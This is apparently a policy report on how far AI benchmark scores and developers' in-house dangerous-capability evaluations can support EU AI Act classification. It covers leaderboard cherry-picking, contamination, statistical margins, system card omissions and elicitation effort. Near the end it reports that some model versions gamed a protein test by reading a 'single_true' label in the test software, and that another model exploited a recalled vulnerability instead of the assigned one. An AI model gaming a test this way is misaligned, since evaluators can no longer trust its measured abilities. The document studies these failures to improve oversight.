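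Epoch AI gives the benchmark the label "Not enough info". Version 2.0 has since replaced version 1.1 on Cognition's leaderboard. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the company's own comparison. If version 2.0 reports results in as many ways as version 1.1 did, readers need to know which score, task set, scaffold and effort setting the figure refers to before they can interpret it. Developers also choose which rivals to include in their own comparisons. The figure may well be accurate, but it is weaker evidence of a ranking than a table from someone who tested every model in the same way.

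### Private testing and selective reporting

A developer can also raise its position by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes produce a ranking that the industry and the press follow closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the site let a few developers test several private versions at once without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard could also differ from the one available to the public. The Llama 4 entry that reached second place was a variant tuned for conversation, not the released model.

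Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even when all the versions are equally good. The usual size of the chance error in a score, called its standard error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 80% on 100 questions, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Suppose that a developer has 27 versions, each with a true ability of 80%, and tests each one on its own random set of 100 questions. The luckiest version will score about 88% on average, so the developer can advertise an 8-point improvement without having improved anything.

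Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers can therefore fit a model to the test without training it on the exact questions.

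Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models competing on the leaderboard and believed the site was showing them to users too rarely. This is a reason for some caution, though the researchers disclosed it. Chatbot Arena replied that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as it had helped many other developers. This reply does not address the complaint about unpublished scores.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every result permanently and limit private versions to, for example, three at a time. A regulator could apply the same idea to any benchmark by asking the provider to list every run it made. Retesting on fresh questions is also a good check, because a score that was mostly luck will usually fall.

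### Keeping the questions secret

Many benchmark designers now publish scores but withhold the questions. This prevents most contamination, but the public then has to trust whoever holds the questions.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, works this way. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier in Epoch AI's tests, and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Epoch AI ran both models with the same scaffold at maximum reasoning effort, so these scores are easier to compare than those in developers' announcements. But readers cannot check whether the reference answers are right, and TheoPhysEval shows that experts' private answers can contain errors. Readers also have to trust that no developer has seen the questions.

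Test questions are hard to keep secret even if the organisation holding them is careful. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests under those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. What the public could learn about the model's ability therefore depended on an agreement about data storage. Cryptographic methods might eventually reduce how much evaluators and developers need to trust each other.

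An alternative is to keep the questions secret until the test and publish them afterwards, as Chandra and colleagues did. Anyone can now inspect their 50 problems and look for more mistakes. But developers may train future models on them, so the next test will need new problems from the same small pool of experts. Replacing the problems may be practical for a regulator that tests only a few models a year.

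### Where the AI Act relies on scores

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative. A model meets it by being about as capable as the leading models, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous, and the threshold rises as those models improve. The word "recorded" also implies that someone has measured the leading models.

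Article 51 sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with suitable technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII when making this decision, including the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its benchmark results and its number of business users.

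The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training computation is a crude measure of ability, but developers can calculate it before testing the model, and contamination does not affect it.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that this shortcut would work for long. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, although the category is meant for only the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold, considering capability as well as computing power, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Here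 the phrase mainly refers to progress in models and hardware, not the quality of evaluation methods.

Benchmark scores therefore matter most when a provider argues that its model, though above the threshold, is no longer among the most advanced, or when the Commission suspects that a model below the threshold is among them. Both cases require a way to turn scores on many tests into a ranking.

### A single measure of capability

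*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests such a method. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

Their method uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of several measurements that captures as much as possible of the variation between cases. It suits benchmarks because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The steps are as follows:

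1. Collect the scores of many models on the same benchmarks. The study's example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (science), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread.
3. Calculate the first principal component, which the study interprets as general capability. In the example, it accounts for 69% of the variation between models.
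4. Turn the result into a formula that anyone can apply to a new model.
5. Choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold.

With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The study uses GPT-4o as an example reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99. It leaves the actual choice to the enforcement authority and notes that by July 2025 a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4, would have been more realistic. The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics because it determines how many models the category includes.

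To save money, the study also proposes testing in stages. Under its illustrative cutoffs, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would drop out first, and one that scores below 40% on GPQA-Diamond or 45% on MATH would drop out next. Only the remaining models would take the full set of tests.

Consider an invented model that scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-Diamond, 50% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval. The formula gives 1.95 + 1.64 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.27, so the model is above the threshold. Fairly ordinary problems with the data can change that result or make it misleading:

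| Problem | What happens | Score | Above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four scores are correct | 1.27 | Yes |
| Different set-up | A short output limit cuts off long answers, and MATH falls to 35% | 0.92 | No |
| Missing score | Nobody has run HumanEval, and a statistical estimate supplies 70% | 0.87 | No |
| Inflated score | Leaked questions account for 10 of the 50 points on GPQA-Diamond | 1.27, but 0.94 without the leak | Yes, wrongly |

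Testing in stages makes the set-up problem worse. A score of 35% on MATH is below the cut-off for the second stage, so the model would drop out before anyone calculated its overall score.

Similar problems affected the study's own data. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, well above GPT-4o's 48%. That score is hard to believe, and it may be a statistical estimate that the researchers used to fill in a missing value. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with known failures, and recommend that the regulator specify exactly how to run each test. This would prevent most such errors but not contamination, for which they suggest hidden questions, statistical checks and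 reports from whistleblowers.

In the study's tests, adding random errors to the scores and removing benchmarks changed the overall order of the models little. But small changes can alter the classification of models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. About four more correct answers on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would have put it above the threshold, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

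A single measure of general capability can also miss a specialized model. The first component leaves 31% of the variation unexplained, so a model that is average at most things but exceptional at finding software vulnerabilities could fall below the threshold. The Commission would then need to use its power to classify the model by decision.

Finally, benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that models had already saturated HumanEval by May 2025. Their proposed full set also included a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI abandoned a few months after the study came out. They recommend replacing saturated benchmarks every six months, and count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one point of its maximum. By that rule, SWE-bench Verified would not have counted as saturated, because the best score was 80.9%. The proposal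 permits lowering the maximum to allow for the faulty tests, but even with a maximum of about 84%, the best score would have been about 3 points short. A regulator would therefore also need audits like OpenAI's to notice that a benchmark has stopped being useful.

The weights in the formula are almost equal once they are on a common scale, ranging from 23% to 26%. A plain average of the four scores would probably give much the same ranking, and the study offers a simplified version along these lines. A regulator may prefer a simple average because it makes a classification easier for a provider to dispute and for the public to understand.

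### Current indexes and unreleased models

Private organisations already publish such rankings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. This handles missing scores better than filling in a table, but it still assumes that the tests each model took were fair and that the scores came from comparable set-ups.

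Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, avoids much of the set-up problem by running the same tests on every model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists a configuration called "Max, Default Fallback" at the top of the company's Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. The name suggests that a different model may have answered some of the questions, as happened with the earlier Fable 5. In that case, Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks and included those answers in the total.

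No index can rank a model that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos limited to approved organisations. Independent testers could not evaluate the earlier Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Yet the Code's glossary generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the "model" whose risks a provider must assess. The public record therefore covers Fable, although the risk depends largely on Mythos. Fable 5's lower score on GPQA-Diamond, 55.56%, is about what the Joint Research Centre study recorded for DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024.

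Gaps in the record also affect how other models are classified. If the strongest models are missing, the most advanced models on record will be weaker than the real leaders, and more models will match them. The regulator could then supervise too many ordinary models while having no public evidence about the few that matter most. It can avoid this only by getting results from the developers or testing the missing models itself.

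### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also relies on benchmark scores in Appendix 2, which lets a provider reduce its assessment of a new model for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models.

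The new model must meet three conditions. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. Second, the provider must know of no difference between the new model and the reference model that could materially increase the risk. Third, the new model's scores on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, for both general capabilities and the particular risk, must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

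The exemption makes sense in principle, because a provider that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model should not have to repeat months of testing. But it is difficult to show that two scores are equal.

Suppose both models score 80% on a benchmark of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, as calculated above. If the chance errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 11 points either way. So the new model could be considerably better than the old one even though their scores are identical.

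Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 12,300 questions, and GPQA-Diamond has 198. Comparing the models question by question requires fewer. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the 95% margin on 100 questions falls to about 6 points, and a 1-point margin takes about 3,800 questions. That is still far more than most specialised tests contain, and an outsider cannot make this comparison from the two published averages. Running the same questions repeatedly reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but the questions may still be unrepresentative by chance.

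These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. In TheoPhysEval, the open model GLM 5.3 solved 26 of the 50 problems without internet access but only 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues attribute the drop largely to a group of linked problems, in which one early sign error carried through to the later answers. A benchmark with linked questions provides less information than one with the same number of independent questions.

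Applied strictly, the requirement that *all* scores be no higher would reject most models that are exactly as safe as the reference model. If two models are equally capable, the new one has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. With six unrelated benchmarks, the probability that it scores higher on none of them is about 1 in 64, so the rule needs some tolerance.

The Code is unclear about how much tolerance it allows. The more natural reading is that uncertainty should count against the exemption, so a provider with a short or noisy test needs a new model that scores clearly below the reference model. A provider might instead read "margin of error" statistically and argue that any difference too small to be significant is acceptable. A shorter benchmark would then make the exemption easier to get, because a provider could excuse a gap of 10 points on a test with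 100 questions. The word "negligible" and the Code's instruction to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" both count against this statistical reading.

The AI Office could settle the question by publishing a maximum score difference and a minimum level of precision. For example, it could grant the exemption only if the 95% margin of error rules out an improvement of more than 3 points. It would also need to check whether the reference model had trained on leaked questions, which would inflate its score and could make a more capable successor appear no better. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is too easy to show whether one is more capable.

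## In-house evaluations and what developers leave out

Much of the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities comes from tests that its developer designs and runs. The public learns about these tests mainly from the system card, the developer's report on a new model's testing and safeguards at release. Even a long and careful system card leaves out some of what an outsider would need to check the results.

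### From threat scenario to release decision

The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough for a reader to follow an in-house evaluation from beginning to end.

An in-house evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model and what currently stops them. OpenAI's safety policy sets two danger levels. A model reaches the High level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work without human help. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skills, especially the tacit knowledge that researchers gain through practice and rarely write down. Outsiders who dispute this hypothesis cannot see the analysis behind it.

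Next, OpenAI chooses tasks that measure the missing skill. It used four tests for the High level and compared Astra's scores with those of human experts:

| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols) | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
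| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab protocols) | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the group. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score someone would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer.

Readers can do some checking with these figures. ProtocolQA is the only test on which Astra stayed below the threshold. With 108 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score of 45.4% is about 9 points either way, which just reaches 54%. So if refusals count as correct, Astra's score is not clearly below the threshold. But outsiders cannot inspect the tacit knowledge questions, which OpenAI wrote with the research firm Gryphon Scientific and has not published. They therefore cannot look for the kind of mistakes that Chandra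 and colleagues found only by rechecking specialists' answer keys.

Outsiders see even less of the test runs. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", without specifying which methods it used on which test. It should also have stated how many times Astra attempted each question, but readers have to infer this from the scores. Astra's ProtocolQA score of 41.36% would fit three attempts per question, because no whole number of correct answers out of 108 gives that percentage, but 134 out of 324 does.

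Mistakes in the runs are also hard for outsiders to notice. OpenAI misconfigured the test when it ran Astra on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing the system card.

OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level, with thresholds based largely on expert opinion. In one of them, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Astra scored 0.528, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600 but would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and attributes it to guidance from internal and external experts, but does not explain why 0.6 is a better choice than 0.5. For the three newest tests, it consulted 14 external experts but did not publish their individual answers, so readers cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed.

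The last step is the release decision. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it exceeded three of the four thresholds, and decided it was not Critical because it crossed none of the thresholds for that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the internal procedure OpenAI has committed to. The company compiles the results in a report for its Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the leadership, but the leadership can also decide without the group. The public learns the outcome but does not see the report.

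Other companies rely less on fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card, explains that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a given threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets the company consider more kinds of evidence, but an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a threshold.

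### Two developers on the same risk

Anthropic's CB-2 danger level is similar to OpenAI's Critical. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach this level. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees with the conclusion but criticises the testing.

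| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four prediction tests, three of them using unpublished laboratory data | Mainly red-teaming by experts and non-experts, plus automated tests such as RNA design |
| Elicitation | Tools described for some tests, and a version trained not to refuse on at least three | For RNA design, a GPU and two hours of tool use |
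| Attempts and budget | Neither attempts nor token limits stated | For RNA design, one million tokens |
| Human baseline | None given | For RNA design, people who had up to two or three hours |
| Threshold | A number for each test | Largely expert judgement |
| Result | Below all four thresholds | Below CB-2 |
| Outside biological testing | By SecureBio, a non-profit | None disclosed |

OpenAI's conclusion is easier to follow because each test has a score and a threshold. Anthropic's depends heavily on a few people. According to the review, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Expert red-teaming may well be closer to the real threat than a prediction test, since it can show whether a model gives good strategic advice. But it is hard to generalise from three people's opinions, because another three might have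 disagreed.

Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI about the resources it gave the model on the RNA task, which allowed the reviewers to question whether the model had enough. The reviewers put the cost of one million tokens at $50 and researchers' pay at $150–250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had about 2–10 times the model's resources. By their own figures, the gap could be as much as 15 times, though money is a crude way to compare a person with a model. They suspect that a larger budget would have raised the score, and they asked Anthropic to show how performance changes with more computing power. OpenAI's tests may have the same weakness, but outsiders can't question them in the same detail without knowing the budgets.

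The two companies are easier to compare on hacking because both use the public benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms its earlier Claude Opus 5 on both. But OpenAI slightly changed ExploitBench's scoring between two of its system cards, which raised the scores a little. It also warns that Astra's perfect score on the benchmark may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a private version from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. This version measures Astra's ability better, but rivals cannot run it on their own models.

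Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, and manipulation. For each, it has separate sections on the threat scenario, the capability assessment and independent testing. This consistent layout makes omissions easier to notice. If every developer used it, a regulator could compare their reports section by section.

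### What studies of disclosure have found

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is the most detailed comparison of system cards. It scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting checklist from McCaslin and colleagues. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and then settled their disagreements as a group. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

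*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* summarises 23 criteria, 16 of which were met in full or in part by at least one report. But the best-documented test in the o3 report met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Each company could therefore improve its report a good deal by including the kinds of detail the others already publish.

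None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Omitting that last item makes a conclusion particularly hard to challenge, because a developer can explain away almost any score after seeing it.

The same study shows how much an omitted detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, required models to pick all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The system card mentioned the answer format, but few readers would have realised that the easier version could hide the improvement. OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

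The study covers only three reports, and its researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so typical disclosure was probably worse. All three researchers also helped design STREAM. The Astra system card does better on several points, such as the number of questions and the expert baselines. It still describes elicitation only in general terms, and it describes the biology questions but includes no example.

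The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about their 2025 models with the Code of Practice's requirements on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some methods. OpenAI, for instance, gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. The comparison lists Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as "Not Mentioned". Those five companies may have used good methods without describing them, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

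Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI studied companies' promises instead of their reports. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks, from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%.

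Several of the criteria concern outside checks on in-house testing:

- On letting outsiders vet or contribute to test protocols, no company scored above 25%.
- On letting outsiders repeat its tests, Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25%, and both kept the decision to themselves.
- On promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, all 12 companies scored 0%.

These scores measure written commitments, which can differ from practice in either direction. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card despite promising to share its results. OpenAI's framework scored 90% for explaining how the company makes its elicitation thorough, yet the Astra system card has little detail on what OpenAI did. The study assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that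 came third.

### A measure that only Anthropic can produce

Some in-house measures concern a developer's own work, so outsiders cannot repeat them without access to the company. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Policymakers have good reason to want this number, because if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, new models may arrive faster than regulators can assess them. But to check it, an outsider would need the records of Anthropic's research projects, which are among its most valuable secrets. They would also need to know what counts as "leading" a piece of work and how Anthropic weighted small tasks against large ones. Ratings by Anthropic's models add uncertainty, since a model might rate a similar model's work too highly.

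The increase since February is probably better evidence than the 26% figure, because a consistently generous rater would inflate the figures for both months. But this holds only if the rater, the instructions and the mix of projects stayed much the same. Anthropic could make the estimate far easier to assess by publishing the rating instructions and having people rate a random sample of the same work. An outside reviewer could draw the sample under a confidentiality agreement, so the projects would not need to be made public.

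OpenAI's tests of whether Astra can speed up AI research raise a similar problem. In one, the model has to fix real bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to solve. These tasks are more realistic than any public benchmark, but only OpenAI can supply them.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have several good reasons to withhold parts of their tests. The most obvious is that the material may be dangerous. A well-written question about producing a virus can teach the reader something, as can a list of the steps on which a model gives reliable advice. In cybersecurity, the danger is sometimes temporary. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system during testing, and OpenAI withheld the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched. OpenAI could publish far more once the fixes are widely installed.

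Publishing a test can also ruin it, because future models may be trained on the questions, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A good biology test takes months of expert work to replace. The third reason is commercial, since the scaffolds and training techniques a company uses to test for danger also help it build better products.

These reasons apply mainly to the questions, answers and some techniques. They do not justify withholding the number of questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule or the make-up of the expert group. TroubleshootingBench shows how much a developer can disclose about a private test. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory, added three questions about realistic errors to each, and had other experts review them. OpenAI published this description and the expert baseline without revealing any of the protocols.

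Publishing a single sample question can also help readers understand what a test measures. Anthropic described one of its private tests for Claude Opus 4 as 33 questions about biological weapons. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out, readers could not tell whether these questions tested recall of facts or planning. One example with the dangerous parts blacked out would have shown which, and losing one question to contamination would have done little harm to the test. Where even a redacted example is too risky to publish, confirmation from a third party that has seen the details is acceptable, according to the paper.

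However, describing the method is not enough to show that a test works. OpenAI used to test whether models could pick out the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target. It chose similar-looking candidates to rule out easy shortcuts and did not tell the model how many were correct. But when OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some development versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". It has retired the test.

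Astra scored 0% on that test. If naming the right protein was enough for a correct answer, random guessing would have scored about 20%, so a zero suggests that something other than a lack of skill was involved. OpenAI does not explain the score. Outsiders could notice the odd result because OpenAI had described the test's design, but they would need the transcripts to find the cause.

Elicitation is the hardest case because instructions for getting the most out of a model in a weapons test could help someone misuse the model, and may also be commercially valuable. But a report that omits elicitation leaves out much of what a checker needs. A developer could still publish the computing budget, the number of attempts, the types of tools and whether it tested a version trained not to refuse. It could give the exact prompts and training methods to an outside evaluator or, in confidence, to the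 AI Office.

Developers sometimes leave out the fact that a choice is a matter of judgement. OpenAI discloses that it counts refusals as correct answers, but Martino Lena points out that nothing in the system card distinguishes this choice about which error to prefer from a technical one. She proposes a public list of the points at which such choices arise.

### What rivals cannot learn

Competitors are well equipped to find faults in a test, but they cannot run their own models on TroubleshootingBench because it is secret. They therefore do not know whether those models would also pass OpenAI's threshold. They can see that Astra scored 48.4%, but they cannot tell from that score how their own tests compare in difficulty.

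Developers also miss out on better methods when others don't publish what they learn. If one company discovers that a certain kind of fine-tuning doubles a model's score on a dangerous task, the others may keep underestimating their own models for months. Publishing such findings can prevent this even when the test stays private. Because OpenAI explained why it retired the protein test, any developer with a similar test can now check its software for revealing labels.

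The gap is also a legal problem, because a provider may fall short of the Code of Practice's standard without knowing it. Providers have little commercial reason to improve their methods, because better elicitation costs money and tends to produce higher scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, which can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. If customers and investors cannot tell thorough testing from weak testing, the company with the weaker tests may look safer.

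Some companies' policies depend on rivals' capabilities too. Stelling and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks they studied let each company consider competitors' practices when deciding how much protection was enough. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the overall risk. To apply such a clause properly, a company needs to know what its rivals' models can do, but rivals publish only part of their evidence. An exaggerated claim by one company could therefore lead another to weaken its safeguards.

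### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum and the taskforce

Companies exchange some of this knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among experts at member firms and describes an emerging consensus on which hacking capabilities should count as thresholds and how to test for them. A developer with a small safety team can use the paper to check whether it has missed a type of test, and a regulator can use it as evidence of what providers accept as best practice.

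But the reports do not let anyone compare companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* presents itself as a "field-wide perspective" rather than a description of any one organisation's methods. Readers can learn that companies use a technique, but not which companies use it, how well or on which models. The reports may also omit the most advanced methods, because consensus tends to settle on what every member can accept. Members may share more in private. Stelling and colleagues, for example, read Microsoft's framework as indicating that the company gives the Forum substantial detail about its safeguards. That may help other members, but not the public or developers outside the Forum.

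The taskforce of companies that have signed the Code of Practice has one advantage over the Forum, which is that the AI Office chairs it and can compare what a company tells the group with what it puts in its confidential safety report. The AI Office could ask each company for its usual token budget, number of attempts and number of expert testers, and then circulate the ranges without naming companies. A company that gives its model one million tokens would then learn that its budget was low if the others all gave ten million.

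Leaving out the names would offer limited protection, because so few companies develop models with systemic risk that members could often guess whose figures they were reading. The companies with the best methods have the least to gain from sharing them. Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, Reflection and Moonshot, would not learn what the taskforce knows unless the AI Office published it.

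## Why a low score is harder to verify than a high one

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually has to argue that the model cannot do something, such as guide a novice through making a virus. This is much harder to establish than that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test computer, it can do so under those conditions, and a checker with the logs can rule out a leaked answer or a faulty grader. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, but it may also be a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little computing time or a refusal.

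A score is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI warns that more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out abilities in GPT-6 Astra that neither it nor its partners observed in their tests. METR also treats its time horizons as lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the others, so it may have underestimated the others by more. Starace also cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 evaluation papers, in which the typical paper's test conditions were about 11 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of testing.

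Repeated failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. That conclusion only becomes more credible as testers try harder to elicit the ability, so a regulator has to know how hard they tried.

### How attempts add up

The number of attempts is the easiest part of that effort to put into figures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

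1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance of failing once, and raising it to the power k gives the chance of failing every time.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves half of a set of hacking tasks, where one successful attempt counts as solving a task. If the model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, it scores about 40% with ten attempts per task, which is below the threshold, and about 92% with fifty. If the developer doesn't disclose the number of attempts, nobody else can tell whether a different, equally reasonable number would put the model on the other side of the threshold. The number varies in practice. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists up to 50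 attempts on some hacking tests but only five on one of Anthropic's virology tests.

An outsider can't convert a published score from one k to another with the formula alone. An average of 5% could mean a 5% chance on every task, in which case fifty attempts raise the score to 92%. It could also mean that the model always solves the same one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case the score stays at 5%. Most benchmarks are somewhere in between, so the outsider needs the results for each task.

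A score of zero only puts an upper limit on a model's success rate. A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After fifty straight failures, the limit is about 6%, and it takes about 300 failures to bring it below 1%. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who could run the model a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

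Repeated attempts are most useful to people who can recognise the successful one. A hacker quickly finds out whether a break-in worked, but someone with fifty proposed laboratory protocols would have to try them out to find one that works. The realistic number of attempts, k, is therefore usually higher for hacking than for biology.

### What computing time and scaffolds add

Models can also do better with more time on each attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the UK's AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

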